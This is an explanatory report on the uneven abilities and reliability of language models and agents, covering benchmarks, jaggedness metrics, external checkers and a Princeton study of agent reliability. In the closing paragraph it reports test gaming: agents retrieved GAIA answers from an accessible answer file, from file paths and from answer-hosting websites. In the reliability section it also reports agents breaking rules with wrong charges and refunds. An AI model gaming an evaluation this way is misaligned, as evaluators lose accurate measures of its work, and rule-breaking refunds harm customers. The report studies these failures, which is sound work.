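# The jagged frontier of language models, and whether external checking can fix their failures

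## What do "jagged frontier", "reliability" and "external checking" mean?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and so do "agents", which are programs that let a model work through a long task by itself, running code and reading files. The best of these systems now do work that very few people can do, but they also fail at work that most people find easy, and these failures are hard to predict. One proposed remedy is a separate checker that accepts or rejects each of the model's answers before anyone relies on it.

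In September 2026 OpenAI solved one of the Millennium Problems, famous open questions in mathematics that each carry a $1 million prize. Its system proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can sometimes "blow up", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026) reports that the work took 10,000 agents and 88 hours. Two months earlier, one person spent several hours giving jigsaw puzzles to leading models and found them very bad at a task any child can do (August, 2026). In spring 2026 Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*, a chapter of its yearly review of AI, reported a similar weakness, with the best model reading analogue clocks correctly only about half the time.

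Both findings predate Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, and newer models may well do better on puzzles and clocks. The unevenness remains, but Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, reported that Fable's gaps no longer take the form of simple errors. Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, asked the model to rebuild a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and to make it fun. Fable covered all 35 major works on the syllabus, and Mollick's cross-checks found no major mistakes. But the first version was a joyless website for a fifteen-week course with tests, and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick complained, but it caught none of them unprompted. Mollick was unsure whether to blame the AI, a difference in taste or the vagueness of the request.

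### Where the terms come from

Mollick helped name the problem in September 2023, when he, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and seven co-authors posted *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a paper on an experiment with management consultants. The paper describes a "jagged technological frontier", meaning that AI does some tasks easily while others that seem about as difficult are beyond its abilities. In One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, Mollick later explained that the term was meant for strengths and weaknesses that do not match human intuitions of difficulty well. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner suggests picturing a line drawn through tasks that people find roughly equally hard. Some of those tasks will fall well inside the model's frontier, some right on it and some outside.

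"Jagged intelligence" is a slightly later phrase, which Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, posted on social media on 25 July 2024 to describe models that solve complex maths problems but stumble on very silly ones. His example was a model that gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, records that Mollick replied within three minutes with a link to the 2023 paper, and that Karpathy conceded he might have come across it. Metz (2026), in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*, correctly credits Karpathy with coining the phrase, but the idea had been in print for ten months before his post.

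The two terms differ a little in emphasis. "Frontier" describes a boundary between tasks, which matters to someone deciding what work to hand over. Karpathy was describing the system itself and how unlike a human mind it is. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* points out that in people, skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things, but that inference fails for today's AI.

### Unevenness and inconsistency

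People now use "jagged" for two faults. A model may do one task well and a similar task badly. It may also do the same task well on one run and badly on the next.

Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, built a small model that has only the first fault. The 15 puzzle is a grid of numbered tiles that the player slides into order. Bhatia wrote out a million solved puzzles as strings of symbols and trained the model from scratch to predict the next symbol, which amounted to choosing the next move. On 3,000 scrambled boards it had never seen, the model failed twice. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move away from finished, it made a few moves and then lost by trying to slide a tile that could not move. It failed the same way on a board that was already solved. The model gave its opening mistakes a probability of more than 97%, and Bhatia's program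 always played the most probable move, so the model was very uneven but perfectly consistent, and the same board would produce the same failure every time.

Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* shows the other fault. Opper, an AI company, told each model that the user wanted to wash a car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Eleven of the 53 models got it right on a single run. When Opper asked every model ten times, only five were right every time, so six of the eleven had passed the single run without being reliable. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten. These were the models of early 2026, and newer ones may no longer get the question wrong.

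Writers often use "jagged" to cover both uneven skill and inconsistency. Salesforce's *jagged intelligence* defines jaggedness as whether AI performs consistently on simpler tasks, and The Yale Review includes both meanings. Separating them is useful because they call for different precautions. Asking the same question several times and comparing the answers will expose an inconsistent model, but it would not catch the error of Bhatia's puzzle player, which would return the same wrong move with the same confidence.

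"Jagged frontier" fits unevenness across tasks, which is how the 2023 paper used it. The distinction between capability and reliability covers other kinds of unevenness. Capability is what a model can do at least some of the time, and developers usually report it as an average score. Reliability is how consistently and predictably a system succeeds across repeated runs and small changes to the task, and how bad its failures are. Researchers measure the difference with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed.

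A very small change to a problem can make models do worse. The Yale Review describes a test by Apple researchers that used school word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, for a total of 190. The researchers then added that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average. This doesn't change the answer, but in 2025 every model they tested did substantially worse on problems with irrelevant details like this.

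### How a model is made, and why its answers vary

Developers build a model in stages, beginning with pretraining on enormous amounts of text. A training program gives the model a passage with the last word missing, and the model outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The Yale Review's example is a sentence about a professor who gave a student a lower grade than he... The model should give "deserved" a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, to make the actual next word more probable. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, had about 175 billion parameters.

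A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers then train it on feedback. Human workers pick the best of several responses to the same prompt, and further training makes similar responses more likely. Some developers also have another model make these choices.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the most recent major stage of training. The model practises on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, typically in maths and code. When an answer passes the check, training makes the steps that led to it more likely. In his December 2025 essay *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy observed that models trained this way develop strategies that look like reasoning, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations (quoted in Willison, 2025). He named OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, as the first demonstration of an RLVR model, and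 added that RLVR soon consumed computing power that the labs had meant for pretraining.

After this training, the model still outputs probabilities. The software around it usually draws each word at random in proportion to them, which developers call sampling. One early draw can change the rest of the answer. Suppose, to simplify, that the answer to the car-wash question depends on a single word, and that a model gives "drive" a probability of 0.7 and "walk" 0.3. About three runs in ten will then end in "walk", as GPT-5's did. The software can instead take the most probable word every time, as Bhatia's did. That removes most of the variation, but if the most probable word is wrong, the answer will be wrong on every run.

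### What a checker does

A checker, or verifier, is anything that accepts or rejects a proposed answer. It may be a program, a test suite, a proof checker, another model or a person. A checker is external if it is not the model run that produced the answer, so a fresh run of the same model counts as external, but a model rereading its own work partway through an answer does not.

Suppose a traveller asks a model to plan a trip to Lisbon, flying out on 10 May and home on 17 May, for no more than €2,000. Those requirements, written down exactly, are a specification, which is an explicit statement of what counts as a right answer. A short program can check whether an itinerary meets the specification by comparing the flight dates with 10 and 17 May, adding up the prices and comparing the total with €2,000.

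A checker is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer and complete if it never rejects a right one, where a right answer is one that meets the specification. Let S be the set of itineraries that meet the specification and A the set that the checker accepts. Soundness means A ⊆ S and completeness means S ⊆ A, so a checker with both properties accepts exactly the itineraries in S. Either property is trivial to get by itself, since a program that rejects every itinerary is sound and one that accepts every itinerary is complete.

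Now suppose the program omits baggage fees, so it accepts some itineraries that cost €2,030. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts. If 40 itineraries out of 100 break the specification and the program accepts 4 of those 40, the rate is 10%. The traveller cares about the share of *accepted* itineraries that are wrong, which depends on the model as well as the checker. If the program also accepts the 60 good itineraries, that share is about 6%. If a weaker model got 90 out of 100 wrong, the same checker would accept 9 bad itineraries and 10 good ones, so nearly half of the accepted itineraries would be wrong.

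Even a program with no such bug can't determine whether the traveller will enjoy the week, because travellers want different things and find out by going. Someone could tighten the specification to rule out flights before six in the morning, or museum visits on days when the museum is closed, and a program could check all of that. But the itinerary as a whole would still be a hard-to-check task, meaning that no easy, objective test separates good work from bad, so experts may disagree or have to wait for results. Toner's other examples are planning an event and choosing children's summer camps, which aren't intellectually difficult. Mollick's Auden course is another hard-to-check task. Fable assigned some agents to criticise the text and others to verify its facts, but the course was still dull, which Mollick had to point out himself.

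The gap between a specification and what someone wants appears even in mathematics, where checkers are strongest. Lean is a program that verifies a proof, step by step, against a formal statement of the theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, 42% of them with a complete Lean certificate. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A certificate establishes that the formal statement is true, so if the translation into Lean dropped a condition, the certificate would still be valid, but for a different theorem.

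### Filter and reward

A checker can act as a filter while someone is using the model. For example, the model proposes an itinerary, the checker finds it €140 over budget, and the model tries again with that error added to its instructions. This method is called generate-and-test, and LLM-Modulo, a design by Subbarao Kambhampati's group, extends it to a set of checkers called critics. If the checker is sound, the traveller never receives an itinerary that breaks the specification. But the traveller may not receive an itinerary at all, and every retry takes time and costs money.

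The same program can supply the reward in training, as in RLVR. The model writes thousands of itineraries, the program marks them, and training adjusts the parameters to make passing itineraries more likely. In another post that Willison quoted, Karpathy wrote that for this kind of practice the model must be able to start a new attempt, make many attempts, and have an automatic process reward each one. Budgets and dates easily meet these conditions, but enjoyment does not, because a traveller would have to spend a week on the trip to mark a single itinerary.

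A filter gives a guarantee about each answer it passes, though the guarantee is only as good as the checker and its specification. A reward only makes answers that pass the check more likely, and a model trained against the budget program can still overspend once the program is removed. Bugs in the checker also do more harm in training. The program that omits baggage fees lets through an occasional bad itinerary when used as a filter, but makes such itineraries more common when used as a reward, because training reinforces them along with the good ones. To evaluate a checker in either use, we need to know which failures it removes and which it leaves.

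## How uneven are today's models?

### The consultant experiment

The first careful evidence of unevenness came from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, the paper that named the jagged frontier. Dell'Acqua, Mollick and colleagues gave realistic work to 758 early-career consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Each consultant first did a similar task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a short course on writing prompts. GPT-4 was the most capable model available in mid-2023, when the experiment ran.

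About half of the consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market. The job had 18 parts, from listing ten ideas to drafting a press release. The researchers had confirmed that GPT-4 could do such work from simple prompts. Graders who did not know which consultants had used AI marked the answers from 1 to 10. Consultants without AI averaged 4.4, those with GPT-4 averaged 5.7, and those who had also taken the course averaged 5.9. Consultants with AI completed about 12% more of the parts and worked about 25% faster. When shoe-design specialists marked all 18 parts again, they found a larger gain in quality.

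The remaining consultants had to advise a chief executive which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet of figures, along with notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer, and GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion even when it had both. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants picked the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the course. The course may have made people trust the model more, though the difference between the two AI groups was small enough that it could be due to chance.

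GPT-4 also made the wrong answers more persuasive. Graders who did not know the right brand scored each recommendation for clarity and coherence. Among consultants who picked the wrong brand, those with GPT-4 scored roughly one and a half points higher than those without it. This is worrying for anyone who checks AI-assisted work by how well it reads.

People who quote the experiment often overlook that its brand task was designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong, and adjusted over several rounds of pretests. The researchers showed that a task beyond the frontier can look ordinary to skilled people who do similar work every day, but one deliberately chosen task can't show how common such tasks are. They also measured how consultants performed with GPT-4, whose advice they were free to ignore, rather than how GPT-4 performed alone.

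The experiment is now out of date as a guide to what models can do. Although the paper appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in March 2026 (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026), its results are for GPT-4 from April 2023. Dell'Acqua and colleagues wrote that any given task may move inside the frontier when a new model comes out. Newer models handle a good deal of comparable professional work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that they score between 60% and 90% on tests of tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning, which means they still get between one and four answers in ten wrong.

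### A jaggedness index

The consultant experiment placed tasks on one side of the frontier or the other, but it did not measure how uneven a model is overall. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind, January 2026) proposed a way to measure this.

People are uneven too, and even the average performance of a whole population varies from task to task. Raw test scores don't show whether a model is unusually uneven, because 40% may be an excellent score on one test and a poor score on another. Morris and colleagues therefore compare the model with people on each task. They call a model smooth if its strengths and weaknesses follow the human pattern, even if it is much better or much worse than people overall.

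The first step is to choose the people, who may be ordinary adults or experts. For each task, the researchers take the average human score, μ, and the standard deviation, σ, which measures how widely people's scores spread around that average. If the model scores x, then

z = (x − μ) / σ

is the number of standard deviations by which the model beats the human average, or falls short of it if z is negative.

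Some of these scores could swamp the rest, since a model might beat people by twenty standard deviations at recalling facts. Morris and colleagues therefore clip each z-score at a limit C, which they set at 3 as an example. A z of 20 then counts as 3, and a z of −20 counts as −3. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped scores:

J = √[ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

Here N is the number of tasks, zᵢ is the clipped score on task i, and z̄ is the average clipped score. J is 0 if a model is ahead of people by the same amount on every task, and J can't be larger than C.

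Morris and colleagues work through an example with two tasks. The first is the 2025 AIME, a 15-question American mathematics competition on which people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, scored 13.20, so its z-score is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99. The second is ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that involve working out a rule from a few coloured grids and applying it to a new one. People averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, and the model scored 41%, which gives a z-score of −1.02. With two tasks, J is half the gap between the z-scores, or 1.50.

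The next model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 14.25 in mathematics and 75% on the puzzles. Its z-scores are 2.29 and 0.47, so J falls to 0.91. It is better than the previous model on this pair of tasks, and also more even, because it improved much more on the puzzles than in mathematics, where there was little room left to gain.

Two tasks can't establish a trend, and Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only to illustrate the method. It is easy to see how much depends on the choices behind them:

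- **The tasks.** Suppose we add a third task on which Gemini 3 Pro is at the lower limit of −3. J then rises from 0.91 to 2.19, and the newer model looks more jagged than the older one did on two tasks.
- **The people.** Those who sit the AIME are already strong at mathematics. Ordinary adults would do so badly that both Gemini models would probably reach the upper limit of 3. J would then be 2.01 for the older model and 1.26 for the newer one.
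- **The clipping limit.** With ordinary adults as the baseline, lowering C from 3 to 2.3, which is roughly the level of the best 1% of people, would cut the older model's J from 2.01 to 1.66.

The maximum score on each test also affects J. A model with full marks on both tests would have z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57, giving a J of 0.47. As models approach full marks, J on this pair must therefore approach 0.47, regardless of how they do on other tasks. A falling J may mean only that the tests have become too easy to measure further progress in mathematics.

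### Test results from 2026

Morris and colleagues left measuring real models on a broad set of tasks to future research, so the evidence for 2026 consists of separate test results. The AI Index gives the best-known contrast. Gemini Deep Think won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, working in ordinary language within the normal time limit. But on a test of reading analogue clocks, no model was right much more than half the time, however good it was at mathematics, while people were right 90.1% of the time.

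Some of the other results also look different when compared with human performance. Stanford HAI reports that AI agents fail about one attempt in three on structured tests. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, the best agent's success rate rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%. That was within six percentage points of human performance, so people also failed more than a quarter of the tasks. The agents' failures matter to anyone who relies on an agent, but they are weak evidence of jaggedness in Morris's sense.

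Household work is a much clearer weakness. According to the AI Index, robots succeeded at only 12% of household tasks, even though software had reached 89.4% on a simulated test of handling objects. Hardware and the difficulty of moving around a cluttered room explain some of that gap, so it is not purely a failure of language models.

Visual puzzles used to be a standard example of a task that was easy for people and hard for AI, but models have improved at them very quickly. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026), far above the human average in the DeepMind example. It also scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version.

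ARC Prize, which runs these tests, launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of small games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, and has to discover both the rules and the goal by playing (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The score compares the number of actions the model takes with the number taken by people new to the game. To score 100%, a model must complete every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline, so a low score can mean that the model took too many actions or that it failed to complete levels.

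The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.51% at launch. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised it to 7.78%, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for Astra, which used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2% by early December.

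Those scores come from ARC Prize's standard setup, in which a model can carry forward only the notes it saves. This setup accounted for much of the apparent weakness. In July 2026, OpenAI staff were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics, did badly at two-dimensional puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the two settings they changed. One preserved the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other condensed long histories so that the model could keep using them.

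Zeng and colleagues got an even larger improvement by changing the procedure around the model. They had the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against the game so far, and use it to plan. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.33% to 95.35%, though the researchers reran games that had gone badly and kept the better result. In December, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup but 100% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning. Google's Gemini 4 Argon rose from 49.8% to 97.5% in the same way.

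The standard setup is better for ranking models because it treats every company's model alike. But the adapter seems fairer to me for comparing models with people, because a person playing one of these games remembers what they were thinking a moment ago, and the adapter gives the model that memory too.

 

### The famous simple failures

Most of the failures that made jaggedness famous were on tasks much simpler than these games. For several of these failures, the best evidence predates the newest models.

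| Failure | Latest dated result | Do the newest models still make it? |
|---|---|---|
| Miscounting the r's in "strawberry" | In 2025 Google's chief executive said it seemed to trip up most models | Probably rarely |
| Saying that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9 | Karpathy's example from July 2024 | Probably rarely |
| Being misled by irrelevant details in sums | Every model that Apple's researchers had tested by 2025 did worse | Unknown |
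| Advising a walk to the car wash | In early 2026, 5 of 53 models were right ten times out of ten | Probably not the best ones |
| Misreading analogue clocks | In early 2026 the best model was right about half the time | Unknown |
| Failing coloured-grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 97.5% in July 2026 | No |
| Failing games without instructions (ARC-AGI-3) | 81.2% on the standard setup in December 2026 | Much less often |

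The "probably" entries rest partly on Mollick's report that Fable 5.2's gaps are no longer simple errors. His report draws on one person's experience with long projects, which is weaker evidence than hundreds of trials of each question would be. The car-wash entry has somewhat better support, since a few models had already stopped making the mistake by early 2026.

It is harder to tell whether the findings of Apple's study apply to today's models. The kiwi problem tests whether a model can ignore a detail that looks relevant, and a model could learn to solve that problem while still being misled by a stray fact in a contract or a medical history. Better scores on ordinary word problems wouldn't show that a model had learned to ignore such details, because the models in the study could often solve the problems before the researchers added the extra detail.

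All of these failures are harder to retest once they become well known. After a question has circulated for a year, its answer is in the text that models learn from, so a model may get "strawberry" right without being any better at counting letters. Researchers call this contamination, and Stanford HAI lists it as one reason test scores can be too high. A fair retest would need new words, errands and word problems.

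Faulty tests can also make models look worse than they are. If the answer key is wrong, a model can lose marks on an easy problem for giving the right answer. Stanford HAI cites a review that found invalid questions in nine widely used tests, with a rate of 42% for GSM8K, a set of school word problems. But the chart behind that figure appears to show the share of invalid questions among the 50 that a statistical method found most suspicious, so the rate for the whole set is probably much lower.

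### Scores that rise together

There is also good evidence that models are less uneven than their famous failures suggest. A model's score on one test helps a lot in predicting its score on another, which we wouldn't expect if its skills were unrelated.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how different tests rank the same models. A rank correlation of 1 means two tests put the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median correlation across pairs of tests was 0.73. It was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for tests in different categories.

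Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a similar result using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. That sum captured about half of the variation, and its weights were all positive and fairly similar. SimpleBench, a test of trick questions about everyday situations, had a weight of 0.27, close to the 0.30 for a test of graduate-level science. Models that were better at hard science therefore tended to be better at the trick questions too.

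*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found the same general pattern among 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, using 14 tests. Krakauer compares it with the pattern in people's scores on mental tests. Psychologists call the common factor behind that pattern *g*, for general intelligence.

Part of the agreement between tests comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI points out that some tests include models ranging from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Agreement might be much weaker among models released within a few months of each other.

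The frontier can be very jagged even when scores on different tests are perfectly correlated. Suppose that three successive models score 70%, 85% and 99% in mathematics, and 20%, 35% and 50% at reading clocks, while people score 40% and 90%. Both tests rank the models in the same order, so the correlation is 1. But every model is better than people at mathematics and worse at reading clocks. The correlation shows that the skills improve together, but not how far apart they are at a given moment, which is what J measures.

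Besides the common factor, Epoch AI found a second, much weaker pattern, on which Anthropic's Claude models scored highest. These models were good at working as agents but comparatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI offers two explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives performance on every task, so improving it raises every score. In a "contingent" world, the skills are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Epoch AI took the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models had not become exceptional at mathematics as a side effect.

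That relative weakness quickly became a strength. By December 2026, Levent Alpöge had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, as Faisal mentions. Either explanation could account for this change. Anthropic may have invested in mathematics, or a more general improvement may have carried over to it.

### Is the frontier smoothing?

The weaknesses that people have measured repeatedly are shrinking, sometimes within months. ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest case. It is much less certain that models are becoming more even overall, because that also depends on their strengths and on tasks that nobody has turned into a test.

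The choice of tests can make models look more or less uneven than they are. Researchers look for tasks that models fail, and Epoch AI suspects that tests with poor scores from top models attract more attention. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. So there will always be a new example of something models can't do, even if such examples are becoming rarer. But developers can work on a weakness once a public test has exposed it, so following only the old tests would make models look more even than they are on tasks that no test covers.

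Models' strongest abilities are also hard to measure. A model that gets full marks on the AIME can't improve its score by proving a famous theorem, so the standard tests miss much of the recent progress in mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, judged that Fable 5.2 would not be noticeably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, but recommended it for difficult, complex or long tasks. If that is right, some of the latest progress has improved models' strongest abilities more than their weaker ones, although everyday tasks may have little room left for improvement.

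Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but they acknowledge that a sufficiently advanced system might learn to remove its own weaknesses. Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", which describes the present state fairly well. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can match people across a very broad range of tasks. Mollick complained that Fable produced a dull course and a childish game, flaws that no standard test would have caught.

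To find out whether models' abilities are becoming more even, researchers would have to test several generations of models on the same broad set of tasks, with fresh questions, the same supporting software and the same human comparison group. The tasks would need to be difficult enough to measure superhuman performance, and some would need to be hard to check. Until someone does this, the evidence supports only the conclusion that models are improving quickly at the tasks they do worst. The gap between their worst and best performance may be shrinking, stable or growing.

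## Do models become more reliable as they become more capable?

Two agents with the same average score can differ greatly in reliability. Suppose agent A always solves the same 80 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 20, while agent B has an 80% chance of solving any of the 100 each time it tries. Someone who works with A for a few weeks will learn which tasks not to give it, but B may fail at any task, including one it solved the day before.

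Pass@k and pass^k tell these agents apart. If an agent solves a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, then for that task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The score on a whole test is the average across its tasks. Over five attempts, the two agents get these results:

| | Average score | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Agent B | 0.80 | 0.9997 | 0.33 |

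B solves almost every task at least once in five attempts, but it solves only a third of them all five times. If a checker can pick out the successful attempts, B is the better agent. But if the agent issues refunds without review, every attempt is final, and B will treat customers with identical cases differently.

Real agents fall between A and B. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports GPT-5's results on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. METR normally runs each task six times. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on each attempt, it would have succeeded all six times on fewer than 2% of the tasks.

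### The Princeton study

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton measured how reliability has changed as models have improved. They looked at how industries such as aviation and nuclear power judge whether a system is dependable, and found four recurring concerns: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They then devised twelve metrics for AI agents, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

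Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. The main metric is outcome consistency. If an agent solves task t in a share pₜ of its runs, then over T tasks

outcome consistency = (1/T) Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

A task that the agent always solves or always fails contributes 1, and a task it solves half the time contributes 0. Agent A therefore scores 1 and agent B scores 0.36. Other metrics compare an agent's runs by the actions it takes, their order, and the time and money it uses.

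Robustness is whether an agent copes when conditions change. To measure it, the researchers divide the agent's accuracy under the changed conditions by its normal accuracy, and cap the result at 1. They do this for rephrased instructions, technical faults, and changes in data format.

Predictability is whether an agent knows when it is likely to be wrong. After each task the agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100. Calibration compares those ratings with results, so an agent that says 80% should be right 80% of the time. Discrimination takes every possible pair of one success and one failure, and counts how often the agent was more confident about the success. Guessing would give about 0.5. An agent can be perfectly calibrated and have no discrimination at all, for example if it is right 70% of the time and says "70%" after every task. The overall predictability score combines both qualities:

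predictability = 1 − (1/T) Σ (cₜ − yₜ)²

Here cₜ is the agent's confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and yₜ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

Safety in this study means limiting the harm from failures. It is calculated as 1 minus the product of the probability that the agent breaks a rule and the average severity when it does. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, which is the simple average of the other three measures, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

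The Princeton team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason through several steps. People typically answer more than 90% of such questions correctly. In τ-bench's airline customer service tasks, the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used the other 26.

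Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrite each instruction five ways to imitate hurried typing. One rewritten question began "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" In separate tests, they injected faults into a fifth of the agents' calls to outside tools, and changed date formats and data field names.

### What improved and what didn't

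Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid progress in capability brought only small improvements in reliability. They found moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives each agent's scores. Sorting the 15 agents by accuracy and averaging them in groups of five gives a more mixed picture:

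| Average score | Least accurate five | Middle five | Most accurate five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Calibration | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Discrimination | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Robustness to rephrasing | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Share of tasks with no rule broken | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Overall reliability | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

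Calibration improved the most, and Claude models were generally the best calibrated. Some of that improvement follows from higher accuracy alone. An agent that reported 95% confidence after every task would get a calibration score of about 0.38 if it were as accurate as the weakest group and 0.82 if it were as accurate as the strongest, even though its stated confidence would be no better at identifying its mistakes.

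Discrimination does not rise automatically in this way, and it barely improved. The most accurate agent on the tracker solved 80% of its tasks but scored only 0.54 on discrimination, hardly better than guessing. A user would know that about one in five of its answers was wrong, but its confidence ratings would give almost no help in finding which ones. On GAIA, some of the newest models had worse discrimination than older ones. On τ-bench, discrimination has generally improved, but only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 gave confidence ratings that were even modestly useful for deciding which results to trust.

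The agents took similar kinds of action on each run, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a problem in more ways.

Most agents scored close to 1 when tools failed, but that test was easier than it sounds. According to the study's pseudocode, the software around each tool could retry a failed call up to three times before the agent received an error, with the chance of recovery rising from 30% to 70% across those retries. Only about 2% of calls would have reached the agent as failures. Rephrasing caused more problems, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question could lead an agent to run a different web search. Agents have fewer possible actions on τ-bench, so most of the leading models handled rephrasing well there.

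The safety gain is larger than it looks in the table. The least accurate group of agents broke a rule in 15% of tasks, compared with 3% for the most accurate group. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench. However, GPT-4o judged the violations, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that model judges have reliability problems of their own.

### How far to trust the study

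An agent that always fails gets a perfect score for outcome consistency. The least accurate agent on the tracker solved 16.7% of its tasks and scored 0.80, while an agent that solved 50.3% scored only 0.55. Rabanser and colleagues defend the measure by arguing, reasonably, that a fixed set of failures is much easier to manage than failures that change from run to run. But a high score may mean only that the agent fails the same tasks each time. Pass^k avoids this problem because it counts only repeated success.

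Five runs are also too few to show all of an agent's inconsistency. Over five runs, Agent B would score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36, because some of its tasks would come out the same way several times by chance. The researchers also corrected the formula after four readers spotted a mistake in the first version, which gave a score of 0 to every task with mixed results. A task solved four times out of five now scores 0.36.

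The comparison between old and new models may be unfair to the new ones. Where possible, the researchers made the model choose its most probable word each time, though hardware and server load still cause some variation. Six of the 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are reasoning models that don't offer this setting, so they ran with their usual sampling. The extra randomness may have lowered their consistency scores, but they were still generally more reliable than the other models.

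The researchers also found that agents could find the answers to GAIA. The file containing the correct answer was in a folder the agent could open, file paths revealed the name of the test, and some agents went directly to websites that hosted the answers. They blocked all three routes for the final version, and the main conclusion did not change.

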